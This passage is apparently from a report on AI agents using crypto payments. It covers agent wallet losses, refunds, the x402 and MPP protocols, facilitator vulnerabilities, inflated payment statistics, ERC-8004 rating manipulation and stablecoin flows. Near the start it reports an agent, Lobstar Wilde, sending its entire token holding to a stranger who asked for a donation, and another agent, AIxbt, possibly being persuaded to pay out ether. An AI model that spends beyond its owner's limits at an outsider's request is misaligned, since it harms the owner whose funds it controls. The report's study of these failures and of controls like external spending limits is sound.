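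AI should help defenders most with new contracts, because the owners can check the code for flaws before attackers see it and can still change it. Old contracts are worse off, because if nobody can replace the code, better models help attackers find flaws that the owner can't repair.

### Agents that lose money without a contract flaw

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with its own wallet and an account on X, where it talked to strangers. In February 2026 a user asked it for a small donation, and it sent its entire holding of a token named after it. Its developer, Nik Pash, put the loss at about $450,000, but the token had few buyers, so the recipient could sell the holding for only a fraction of that. By Pash's account, a crash had forced a restart, after which the agent kept its personality but lost its memory of what its wallet contained.

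The stranger's request prompted the payment, but the agent had meant to give away a few hundred dollars at most. It was wrong about its own balance, which it could have checked on the ledger for free. A spending limit enforced outside the model would have blocked the transfer regardless of what the agent remembered.

AIxbt, an agent that posts about crypto markets, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, in March 2025. Its maintainer said an intruder had got into the dashboard used to run the agent and queued instructions there, though many people assumed that someone had persuaded the agent to pay. If the maintainer is right, the case is similar to that of the stolen credentials at Binance, and a model immune to persuasion would also have lost the money. The maintainer had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it clears the AI, and no independent investigation has settled what happened.

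AI can also lose other people's money by writing faulty code. Live Bitcoin News' *OpenAI Drops EVMbench After Claude Vibe Code Disaster* attributes a $1.78 million loss in February 2026 to contract code written with help from Claude Opus 4.6. The people who deployed the code failed to catch the error. Human programmers have made far more expensive mistakes, so this one case can't show whether AI-written contracts are less safe than human-written ones.

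### Refunds from banks and from blockchains

The table compares what a US consumer can do about a bad payment with what the holder of a private key can do.

| Problem | Credit card | Bank account | Private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief makes the payment | Customer owes at most $50 | Customer owes at most $50 if they report a lost card or code within two business days, more if later | No right to a refund from the network |
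| Paid goods never arrive | Chargeback through the card issuer | Usually a claim against the seller | Refund only if an escrow contract held the money |
| The customer pays the wrong person | Refund from the merchant | Bank can ask for the money back | Recipient can send it back |
| The company holding the money fails | Not a deposit | Insurance up to $250,000 | No company holds it |

In a chargeback, the card issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which collects it from the merchant. This can happen months after the sale. Chargebacks protect buyers, but sellers lose the money and usually pay a fee as well. An agent that sells data for a few cents per request couldn't absorb many such fees, so irreversible payments are an advantage for small sellers.

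Bank transfers, like crypto payments, can be hard to reverse. A sender who discovers a mistake can ask for a recall, but once the money has reached the other account, its return often depends on the recipient's consent. The sender's main advantage over someone who sends tokens to the wrong address is that the receiving bank knows who the recipient is, so a court can order repayment.

A bank might not have refunded a payment like Lobstar Wilde's either. US rules for consumer accounts cover unauthorized transfers, but if a customer gives another person access and that person spends too much, the transfer generally counts as authorized until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Lawmakers wrote this rule with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to AI agents. Business accounts have even weaker protection.

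Stolen money is sometimes recovered on a blockchain, mostly when a company can intervene. About 40% of the money stolen from Binance was in stablecoins, and their issuers froze most of it. By 22 November companies had frozen $2.85 billion, while another $2.35 billion sat in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Frozen money still has to be returned, however. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes the return of $28 million, less than half a percent of the loss, as the first major recovery. The stablecoin company BitGo helped return it. Binance had enough money of its own to protect its customers, as a bank would have done.

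Someone without such a company can try to bargain. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that after an attacker took $2.23 million from Hydration, a small DeFi network, its operators paused the network and offered 10% of the money for the return of the rest. Thieves sometimes accept such offers, because money they keep with the victim's consent is easier to spend than money that exchanges are watching for.

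Insurance is the other option. Nexus Mutual, a member-funded pool, sells cover against contract failures, and its members vote on whether to pay a claim. These policies cover listed events, such as a flaw in a named contract, but not an agent's decision to send its money to a stranger. Joining the pool also requires an identity check, so an agent would need a person or company to join on its behalf.

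## Paying for web services by program: x402 and what its traffic shows

A software agent that pays one cent for a weather forecast risks little if the payment cannot be reversed. Making the payment is usually the harder part, because most sellers of data and computing expect customers to open an account, enter a card number and collect an access key. x402 is an open protocol that attaches the payment to the web request instead. Coinbase launched it in May 2025 after developing it with the internet company Cloudflare. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, now oversees it.

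The name x402 refers to a reply code in HTTP, the rules programs follow to request web pages. Code 402 means "Payment Required", just as 404 means "Not Found". Engineers reserved it in 1997, but almost no one used it. Visa attributes this to fixed card fees, which made charges below a dollar uneconomic and left the web dependent on advertising.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the forecast costs 0.01 USDC and the seller accepts payment on Base. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the standard sequence:

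1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: 0.01 USDC, on Base, to the seller's address.
3. The agent signs an authorization, a message that permits one transfer of 0.01 USDC from its address to the seller's. The message contains an expiry time, typically a minute or two away, and a random number that makes it usable only once. The agent repeats the request with this message attached.
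4. The server forwards the message to a facilitator, which checks the signature, the amount, the recipient, the expiry time and the agent's balance.
5. If the check succeeds, the server prepares the forecast.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorization to USDC's contract and pays the gas, and the contract moves the money.
7. The facilitator reports the result, and the server sends the forecast.

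The agent needs USDC but no ether, and it has no account with the seller or the facilitator. The seller needs an address. Some facilitators also require an access key, but a seller that doesn't want to apply for one can run its own facilitator.

The authorization bypasses the smart-account code that enforced a $50 daily limit in the earlier example. When a smart account pays this way, USDC's contract calls only the account's signature check, which can't write to the ledger and so can't add the payment to a running total. Either the service that holds the agent's key has to enforce the daily limit, or the owner has to keep only a day's budget at the paying address.

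### Who has to trust whom

The facilitator never holds the buyer's money. It can't raise the amount or change the recipient, because the signature would no longer match. It can still refuse a valid payment, delay it, or report a settlement that never happened. A seller can catch false reports by looking up the transaction on the ledger.

The agent has to trust the seller, who is paid before sending the forecast and may send something useless. x402 has no refund procedure. An agent that gets a bad forecast loses a cent and can buy elsewhere next time, but for a $500 purchase an escrow contract would be safer. Everyone involved also relies on Circle, which issues USDC. Hodge (2026) found in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, that USDC made up 99.6% of the value of x402 payments.

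Card payments also have separate stages for checking and collecting, but a card company's approval puts a hold on the customer's money. The facilitator's check places no hold, so an agent could spend its last USDC elsewhere while the server is preparing the forecast, and the settlement would then fail.

Wang and colleagues found that many security problems come from this gap. They tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of x402 transactions, against eight rules, such as reporting success only after the payment is on the ledger. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the 49 violations they found led to 31 vulnerabilities.

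| Possible attack | Facilitators exposed | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining goods without paying | 12 | The seller |
| Flooding the service with payments that fail | 15 | The facilitator and its users |
| Making the facilitator pay for unrelated computation | 3 | The facilitator |
| Taking the facilitator's own tokens | 1 | The facilitator |

A buyer can get goods without paying if the server delivers them after the check in step 4 and the settlement in step 6 then fails. Coinbase's sample code for one popular web framework delivered before settlement. A server can prevent this by waiting for settlement, but if it has already placed an order or paid for computing, it may still bear that cost. The researchers demonstrated two of the 12 cases from start to finish. For the other ten, they showed that the facilitator's behavior made the attack possible, because full tests would have meant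 taking goods from real sellers.

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues privately reported the problems to 14 of the 15 operators; they could not find a security contact for the other one. By early February, Coinbase and two other operators had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

A flaw at one large facilitator affects many sellers, because 93% of the 53,576 servers in the study used only one facilitator. Coinbase's facilitator handled far more payments than any other. A seller can switch to another, which limits Coinbase's power over any one sale, but a sudden failure of Coinbase's facilitator would still interrupt most of the traffic.

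### The cost of a one-cent purchase

US card processors commonly charge sellers 2.9% plus 30 cents for an online payment. On a one-cent purchase, the fee would be 30.03 cents, so the seller would lose about 29 cents.

Settlement on Base is much cheaper. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, estimated the gas for 136.7 million x402 payments from 39 sampled transactions:

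$355,583 / 136,708,672 = $0.0026

That is 0.26 cents per payment. With a larger sample of 612 transactions, their estimate fell to 0.10 cents. Wang and colleagues recorded fees on Base in late 2025 that work out to about 0.16 cents. The table uses the highest of these figures.

| Price | Card fee | Card fee as share of price | Gas as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 30.03 cents | 3,003% | 26% |
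| 10 cents | 30.29 cents | 303% | 2.6% |
| $1 | 32.9 cents | 33% | 0.26% |
| $10 | 59 cents | 5.9% | 0.03% |

Gas is still a large expense for the smallest purchases. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) puts it at about a fifth of the median payment on Base, which was 0.6 cents in August 2026. The seller receives the full price because the facilitator pays the gas, usually to attract business. Coinbase began charging a fee per settlement on 1 January 2026.

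Cards can also handle tiny purchases if the seller bundles them. If a customer pays $10 by card for 1,000 forecasts, the card fee is 59 cents, or 0.059 cents per forecast, which is less than any of the gas estimates. If gas costs 0.26 cents per purchase, prepaying by card becomes cheaper than x402 after about 130 one-cent purchases from the same seller. x402 therefore saves money mainly for an agent that buys a little from each of many sellers. For a regular customer, its advantages are that it needs no card or account and leaves no prepaid balance with the seller.

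### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, and Tempo, a payments blockchain that Stripe helped create, have written an alternative to x402 called the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). They published it on 18 March 2026 and submitted it to the IETF, which maintains many internet standards, according to API Evangelist's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*.

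A purchase starts in much the same way. According to Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)*, the server replies with code 402 and a "challenge" that states the terms. The agent pays and repeats the request with a "credential" that proves payment. The server then returns the forecast with a receipt.

MPP has no separate facilitator. The seller's server either checks the payment itself or uses a payment company. BlockEden.xyz (2026), which sells access to blockchains, notes that Stripe and Visa wrote their own payment methods into the specification. A seller who chooses Stripe therefore has to trust Stripe and have an account there.

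The Machine Payments Protocol also supports payment methods other than stablecoins. Its *Frequently asked questions* lists three methods already in use: stablecoins on Tempo, cards, and Lightning, a network for small bitcoin payments. An agent can pay by card without a stablecoin wallet, but a person or company has to hold the card.

MPP can make very small purchases cheaper through sessions. Dune, which sells blockchain data, distinguishes a "session" from a "charge", which puts one payment on the ledger for each request. In a session, the agent first locks money in an escrow contract, the seller meters the agent's use off the ledger, and the contract pays out the total at the end. In such arrangements, the agent usually signs a new running total with each request and the seller submits only the last one, so a thousand requests need just a few transactions. If the agent stops signing, the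 seller stops serving and loses at most the price of one request. BlockEden.xyz reports that x402's second version made reusable sessions possible, though only as an add-on.

Sessions are useful when the price isn't known in advance, as with an AI model that charges by the length of its answer. x402 has a variant for this that lets the buyer authorize a maximum, but hardly anyone uses it. Ling and colleagues found that the 11 addresses advertising it on Base had earned at most $1,041 in total.

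Visa, which contributed to MPP, reports that the protocol handled about 115,000 payments worth $25,000 in total in its first few weeks. Payment counts are a poor way to compare MPP with x402, though, because one MPP settlement can cover thousands of requests.

### How much of the traffic is real demand?

Ling and colleagues examined x402 payments on Base over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The exchange with code 402 takes place on the web, so the ledger doesn't label payments as x402. The researchers instead counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorization and went through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million.

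Measuring real demand requires separating payments by customers from payments people make to themselves. The usual signs of fake trading don't help here, because a real agent may also run day and night and pay the same tiny amount thousands of times, and a company that supplies wallets to its customers may fund them all from one address.

The researchers instead tested whether the money ever reached anyone other than its original owner. For example, an owner could put $50 into each of ten wallets and have them buy forecasts at one cent each from the owner's own shop. The shop then sends the money back to the address that funded the wallets. The ledger now shows 50,000 purchases, but the owner still has the $500. The facilitator pays the gas, which comes to $130 at 0.26 cents per purchase.

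To find such loops, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where each seller's takings went. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or a contrived pattern in their addresses. They didn't group wallets merely for having withdrawn money from the same exchange, since an exchange has many unrelated customers. Then they sorted the payments:

| Group | Definition | Share of payments | Value |
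|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. The largest internal group belonged to a payment service called lnpay. Its wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the original funder. The researchers make no claim about lnpay's intentions. A company might use such a loop to record usage by customers who have already paid another way, so the internal group could contain real demand that the ledger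 doesn't show.

They therefore give a range of $187,861 to $20.3 million for independent demand. The upper figure includes everything they couldn't prove fictitious. The lower figure includes only the unattributed money that went to services listed in Coinbase's catalog of x402 sellers. It isn't a true minimum, because owners who hid the link well enough could still have been buying from their own listed services. It also leaves out real services that aren't in the catalog.

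The researchers tried to narrow the range by training a model on 438 payers that seven people had labeled real or manufactured. The model classed 88% of the unattributed payers as manufactured. But the labelers could easily have mistaken a real agent for a script, and the researchers treat the result only as an estimate.

The catalog also suggests that demand is small. Its 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 distinct payment addresses, of which 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two operators had used templates to generate 77% of the listings, which earned them about $2,234. Barely half of the 910 web hosts behind the listings still asked for payment when contacted.

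Payers of the cataloged services were more active at some hours of the day than others, while payers in the fictitious and internal groups were almost equally active at all hours. The variation suggests that people start many of the real purchases, even if software makes the payment.

### Why a payment count is cheap to produce

A high payment count can benefit a service or a token's promoters. The website x402scan ranks services by completed payments, and some token promoters cite payment counts as evidence of success. The person producing the payments gets the principal back, and the facilitator pays the gas. Ling and colleagues estimate that lnpay's 31.6 million payments used up only $6,917 of its money, or 0.02 cents each.

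The history of x402 traffic is consistent with this explanation. Traffic first surged in October 2025, when people used x402 to buy newly created units of a token called PING in the hope of a profit. The number of paying wallets on Base then fell from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. If new customers had driven the growth, the number of wallets should have risen. Daily payments fell by about 684,000 on 1 January, the day Coinbase's fee took effect. Some of the large operators also shut down that month, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the decline the fee caused.

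Charging a fee for settlement makes each fake purchase more expensive, but only by the amount of the fee. If a facilitator charged 0.2 cents per payment, a million fake purchases would cost $2,000, which a company might think a reasonable price for a place at the top of a ranking.

### Why published totals differ

Several companies have counted x402 payments, and each has a commercial interest in the subject. Bitquery sells blockchain data and promotes its query tool in the article that presents its count. TRM Labs sells compliance software, and Hodge concludes that payments by agents will need more monitoring. Visa earns money from cards and funded the research it published with Artemis, a data company. Chainalysis sells payment tracing, and FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports its figures from October. OpenZeppelin (2026) reports a count by Keyrock, a crypto trading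 firm. Ling and colleagues, by contrast, work at universities.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Every USDC transfer by signed authorization, on five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| Keyrock, from OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | Payments by AI agents on blockchains | 176 million | over $73 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Transfers through known facilitators on three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
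| Chainalysis, from FintecDaily | To September 2026 | x402 payments on Base, Solana and others | over 165 million | over $50 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | Transfers through known facilitators on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402 payments, less those identified as self-dealing or tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

Bitquery's total for one month, $2.6 billion, is about 50 times as large as Hodge's for 16 months because it includes the many uses of signed authorizations besides x402. One contract, which moves USDC between blockchains through Circle's transfer protocol, accounted for 88% of the money. Leaving it out reduces the total to $317 million, but this still includes deposits at a trading venue and ordinary shop purchases. Bitquery acknowledges these other uses in its article, although the title gives the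 full $2.6 billion.

It then treats payments of roughly a cent or less as a sign that the payer is an agent. By that test, agents made 71% of August's payments, but most of these came from two loops of repeated payments. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others, worth $57,115 in all. On Base, one wallet had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days. Without these loops, about 2.2 million payments a month remain. The test is crude because it counts a script that pays itself a cent as an agent and misses an agent that buys a $5 report.

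Hodge tried to estimate how much of the money comes from AI agents. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million of the $52.7 million. Hodge then used two tests to identify possible agents among the remaining payers. Under the looser test, a payer's payments had to average less than a dollar and vary in size. Payers that met it accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required activity over several months, plus either payments to more than one seller or an entry in ERC-8004, a public registry of agents. Payers that met it accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money, or about $154,000.

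Both tests assume that agents pay varying amounts. Hodge acknowledges that this excludes an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price, as many probably do. But a script that buys from two sellers at different prices could pass. The $154,000 is close to Ling and colleagues' lower figure of $187,861, but largely by coincidence, because Hodge asked what kind of payer sent the money, while Ling and colleagues asked whether it reached an independent seller.

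Visa and Artemis counted 109.6 million payments after removing self-dealing and tests. Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million payments on Base outside linked groups, so the Visa and Artemis filter cannot have excluded most payments within such groups. Visa also describes the average payment on both x402 and MPP as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give averages of 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP. It probably means the typical payment.

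Chainalysis counted 138 million payments on Base by September 2026, of which 87% were between 0.01 and 10 cents. An earlier Chainalysis report found that payments above $1 had grown from about 49% of the total value in 2025 to 95% in early 2026, according to crypto.news. These findings are compatible. If an agent makes 100 payments of 5 cents and one of $95, 99% of its payments are small, but the large one accounts for 95% of the money. Chainalysis took the shift as a sign that use was moving beyond small experiments. But a few large transfers could have the same effect, and Ling and colleagues found that most of the money on Base never left the groups that sent it.

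Chainalysis's count for September is also only slightly above Ling and colleagues' count for June, even though Bitquery found 9.7 million signed transfers on Base in August alone. Chainalysis probably used a narrower definition or an older list of facilitators.

Even for the same 30 days, the total depends on the method. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives $24 million as reported, $3 million as recorded on the ledger, and $1.6 million excluding self-dealing. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm that would gain from a larger market, so the low figure does not promote the firm's interests.

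More recent growth has been in the number of payments. In the week of 17 August 2026, x402 handled 8.7 million payments, the most in any week so far that year, according to Cryptopolitan (2026). They were worth only $367,950 in total, or about 4 cents each.

Bitquery found that the median x402 seller on Base took in $2.50 in August, and that fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything in August. About 1,300 sellers had received at least ten payments in July, and roughly three-quarters of them were still receiving payments in August. There seems to be a small group of regular sellers, though the count may include shops and addresses in closed loops.

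### ERC-8004 and reputations for agents

An agent that pays an unknown seller in advance needs some way to judge the seller. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, is meant to help by providing a public list of agents, each with a number and a link to a description, and a second list where others can rate them. The standard also describes a register for independent checks of an agent's work, but that register wasn't yet in use when Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the system in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

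They found 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base by 13 May 2026. Most were placeholders, and only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that named at least one service. An entry in this registry is therefore weak evidence that a wallet belongs to a working agent, which also weakens Hodge's stricter test.

The ratings are even less reliable. An agent's owner can't rate it from their own address but can do so from a new one. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each network came without evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent USDC with the kind of authorization that x402 uses.

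The contract averages the ratings it receives and accepts almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating *x* can move the average to any target *t*:

x = (n + 1)t − nm

If an agent has 99 ratings that average 90, one rating of −8,910 reduces the average to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but several ratings together could still shift an average. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. Those four would cost about one cent in total, at the median of 0.27 cents per rating on Base.

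ERC-8004's designers expected this weakness. In the specification, they warn against averaging all ratings and leave it to other services to decide which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that these services don't exist yet.

They also looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who first funded each address. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. On Base, 87% of the rated agents had ratings only from flagged reviewers. These shares may overstate coordination, because a wallet company or an exchange can fund many unrelated reviewers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which is harder to explain without coordination.

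Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only with proof of a payment or a completed task. Proof of payment alone would help little, because an owner can create a real x402 transaction by paying a cent from one of their own wallets to another. The paper also proposes two other measures that would make cheating more expensive, capping the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder and requiring a deposit that a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the rating.

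## How large these systems are and what they pay for

x402 carried $44.1 million on Base in 280 days. Stablecoin transfers of all kinds come to tens of trillions of dollars a year, but very little of that money pays for goods or services. Even less of it goes to sellers who would accept an unidentified program as a customer.

Berkowitz (2026), in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, puts the value of all cryptocurrencies at $1.718 trillion on the morning of 5 December 2026, down $203 billion from a day earlier and nearly $2.7 trillion (about 60%) from the peak in the fall of 2025. The week's selling followed a joint warning about cryptography. The Express Tribune's *Crypto market value plunges below $2tr* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and other companies urged organizations to adopt quantum-resistant methods, and that bitcoin fell nearly 14% on 3 December.

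The market total is each token's latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. Holders could never withdraw that much, because selling pushes the price down. On the evening of 4 December, bitcoin lost about 10% in half an hour.

| Measure | Size in billions | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All cryptocurrencies | $1,718 | 5 December 2026 |
| Dollar stablecoins | $282 | 26 November 2026 |
| DeFi deposits | $84 | 30 October 2026 |
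| Deposits at US commercial banks | over $18,000 | End of 2025 |
| Purchases on Visa cards | about $14,000 a year | Fiscal year 2025 |

The stablecoin figure comes from the data site DefiLlama, as reported in CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026). BIS gave about $320 billion for the end of May, but data providers use different methods, so the gap between its figure and DefiLlama's doesn't show how much supply fell. DefiLlama's series started the year at $303.0 billion, and $14.8 billion of the drop since then came in November.

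Stablecoins have still become a larger part of the crypto market because other tokens lost value faster. EconoTimes' *Stablecoins Exceed $305 Billion* (2026) puts their share at about 11% in September. The figures in the table give a share of 16%.

The DeFi total, from EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026), predates the December crash. DefiLlama's *EVM chain rankings by TVL* (2026) reports $66.1 billion for 13 November, but it covers only the 374 networks that run Ethereum-style contracts, which excludes Solana. Ethereum held $40.2 billion of that total and Base held $5.6 billion.

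Such a total can fall even if nobody withdraws money. EconoTimes' *Ethereum DeFi TVL Reached $43.997 Billion in Oct. 31 Snapshot* (2026) notes that the total is a dollar valuation at one moment, and lists ether at $2,253. By 3 December ether had dropped to $1,572, so any ether that stayed in these contracts throughout lost 30% of its dollar value.

### Counting the same deposit twice

"TVL" in these titles stands for total value locked, the dollar value of the assets deposited in smart contracts. Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues call it a primary measure of DeFi's economic scale. TVL can include the same money several times, because many contracts give depositors a receipt token that other contracts accept as a deposit.

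Suppose someone owns ether worth $1,500 and takes these steps:

| Step | Value added to the count | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits the ether with a service that locks it up with validators and issues a receipt token | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Deposits the receipt token with a lending service as collateral | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Borrows 1,000 USDC and puts it in a trading pool, which issues another receipt token | $1,000 | $4,000 |
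| Deposits the pool's receipt token with a service that pays a bonus on it | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The contracts hold $2,500 in total, $1,500 in ether and $1,000 in USDC, but the simple count is $5,000. It rises to $6,000 if it also includes the USDC lender's original deposit without subtracting the loan.

Double counting also exaggerates losses. If ether falls by 10%, the owner loses $150, but the total falls by $300 because it includes the same ether twice. Data sites can correct for this by leaving out receipt tokens and subtracting loans. But they first have to identify which tokens are receipts, and sites that classify them differently will publish different totals.

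### From transfers to payments

Estimates of stablecoin transfers in 2025 range from $28 trillion to $62 trillion. The lower figure is from BIS, which notes that the largest US interbank payment systems settle as much in less than three business weeks. The higher figure is from *Stablecoin Payments* (Batra, Zevin and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consulting firm BCG and the data company Allium, with data on more than 1,000 stablecoins. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments*, written with the data company Artemis, starts from reports of up to $35 trillion.

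According to all three sources, most of this volume is not payment. Suppose an exchange moves 1,000 USDC between two of its own addresses, a bot then trades the money 20 times, and the last owner buys a translation with it. The ledger shows at least 22 transfers worth $22,000, but only the last $1,000 paid for something. The ledger entries don't show which transfer was the purchase. A card payment carries a code for the type of merchant and often a reference to an invoice.

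Batra and colleagues therefore work from behavior. They start by discarding obvious anomalies, such as an accident in which the company Paxos created 300 trillion dollars' worth of its stablecoin. From the remaining $62 trillion they remove about $50 trillion in transfers by bots, movements within contracts, and bridged or not yet issued tokens. They then count only the largest transfer in each transaction, because a single swap can send the same money through several contracts. That takes out another $7.5 trillion and, after rounding, leaves $4.2 trillion, which they divide by apparent purpose:

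| Apparent purpose | Billions of dollars, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Trading, investment and moving money between one's own wallets | 1,500 |
| Unclear | 950 |
| Movements within exchanges | 700 |
| Customers' deposits to exchanges and withdrawals from them | 400 |
| Deposits to DeFi exchanges and withdrawals from them | 100 |
| Payments for goods and services | 350–550 |

McKinsey reaches a similar result, $390 billion, after excluding trading, companies' internal transfers and automatic loops between contracts. That is about 1% of the $35 trillion.

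To filter out bots, Batra and colleagues exclude any wallet that makes 1,000 or more transactions, or moves $10 million or more, in any 30 days. An agent that buys 34 weather forecasts a day would cross the first limit. The average x402 wallet on Base made 832 payments in January 2026, so many of the busier ones would have crossed it. The method is a sensible way to find payments by people and companies, but it would miss large numbers of payments by busy programs if they existed. For 2025 the omission makes no visible difference, because all of x402's traffic is too small to change the rounded total.

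Another of their findings suggests that the filters remove some ordinary payments. They count about $400 billion in deposits to exchanges but only $5 billion in withdrawals, and explain that customers keep trading the same coins inside the exchange. But if the other $395 billion had stayed there, exchanges would have held more stablecoins than existed, since all stablecoins were worth only about $307 billion at the end of 2025. Exchanges probably redeemed some with the issuers. They also pay withdrawals from a few very active addresses, which the limits on busy wallets would exclude, so a payment to a shop directly from an exchange account would be missing from the payments total.

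Batra and colleagues call their range a lower bound because they classify doubtful transfers as trading, but other errors push the total up. They have to guess from behavior whether two addresses have different owners, and that guess can be badly wrong when linked wallets pay each other, as they did in 85% of x402 payments on Base. Their examples of business payments also include "intercompany funding" and "treasury positioning", in which a company moves its own money without buying anything.

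### Who pays whom

McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* divides the $390 billion into four groups, which match those of Batra and colleagues. The last column gives McKinsey's estimate of the share of each kind of payment worldwide that is made in stablecoins.

| Payment | McKinsey, billions | Batra and colleagues, billions | Share of worldwide payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business to business | $226 | $150–230 | 0.01% |
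| Person to person | $77 | $90–130 | 0.37% |
| Person to business | $76 | $90–130 | 0.11% |
| Business to person | $11 | $20–60 | 0.01% |
| Total | $390 | $350–550 | 0.02% |

McKinsey also gives about $90 billion for payroll and remittances, the money that migrants send home. The person-to-person and business-to-person rows add up to $88 billion, so the two totals probably cover the same payments. Payroll can't be much more than the $11 billion that businesses paid to people, which also includes refunds and the earnings of online creators.

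The two studies' estimates agree less than the table suggests. McKinsey reports that business payments grew by 733% in a year, which implies about $27 billion in 2024. Batra and colleagues report growth of about 65%, which implies $91 billion to $139 billion. Because the implied 2024 figures differ by a factor of at least three, the 2025 estimates may be close partly by chance.

The two estimates also compare stablecoin payments with very different totals. Batra and colleagues put payments worldwide at $200 trillion a year. McKinsey's share of 0.02% implies a total of nearly $2,000 trillion, which must include far more transfers between businesses. Stablecoins carry about one dollar in 450 by the first total, or one in 5,000 by the second. Visa is a more concrete comparison. Its cards alone carry about 36 times McKinsey's estimate of stablecoin payments.

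McKinsey attributes $245 billion of the stablecoin payments to senders in Asia, nearly all of them in Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, and less than $1 billion each to Latin America and Africa. This is surprising because supporters often describe stablecoins as a tool for people in countries with weak currencies, and BIS lists saving in dollars there as their second use after crypto trading. Counting by sender will understate poorer countries' share of remittances, since they mostly receive them, but that can't explain such low figures for business payments.

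Most of the money also moves on a network that agents rarely use for payments. Batra and colleagues find that 60% to 80% of payments run on Tron, a low-fee blockchain where USDT is the main dollar token. Tron's share fell from about 74% to 60% during 2025 as larger and more regulated companies chose other networks. An agent built for x402 usually holds USDC on Base. To pay a supplier who takes only USDT on Tron, it has to swap USDC for USDT and bridge the funds to Tron.

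### What a program can buy directly

The largest row in the table, payments between businesses, is a poor guide to how a program without an owner could use stablecoins. When a Singapore importer pays a factory in stablecoins, both are registered companies with a contract, and the stablecoin only replaces the bank transfer. Payments from people to businesses are a better guide. According to Batra and colleagues, they go mostly to gaming, gambling, subscriptions and other digital services with customers in many countries. These sellers deliver online, and many of them don't need to know who the customer is.

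Data is the easiest thing for software to buy. The x402 sellers in Coinbase's catalog sell it without requiring an account, though few have earned much.

Customers can buy computing with cryptocurrency on a small scale. Akash, a marketplace where owners of spare servers bid to run other people's software, began accepting USDC in 2023. The customer locks money in an escrow on Akash's blockchain, and the server's owner draws it down as the software runs. The large cloud companies instead bill an account holder in ordinary money.

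The domain and hosting company Namecheap has accepted bitcoin since 2013. Industry rules require the seller of a domain name to collect the registered holder's name and contact details. A program could therefore pay for a domain without help, but it would still need a person to be listed as the holder.

Freelancers need only an address to accept stablecoins from anyone. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands and physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. The site is better evidence that freelancers are willing to work for agents than that agents have much work to offer. The small total for payments from businesses to people suggests that freelance work paid in stablecoins is still rare. Batra and colleagues see it mainly at crypto companies and at platforms with workers in many countries.

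### What needs a go-between

Most shops want dollars in a bank account. A program that holds stablecoins can still pay them through a company that takes the tokens and sends the shops dollars.

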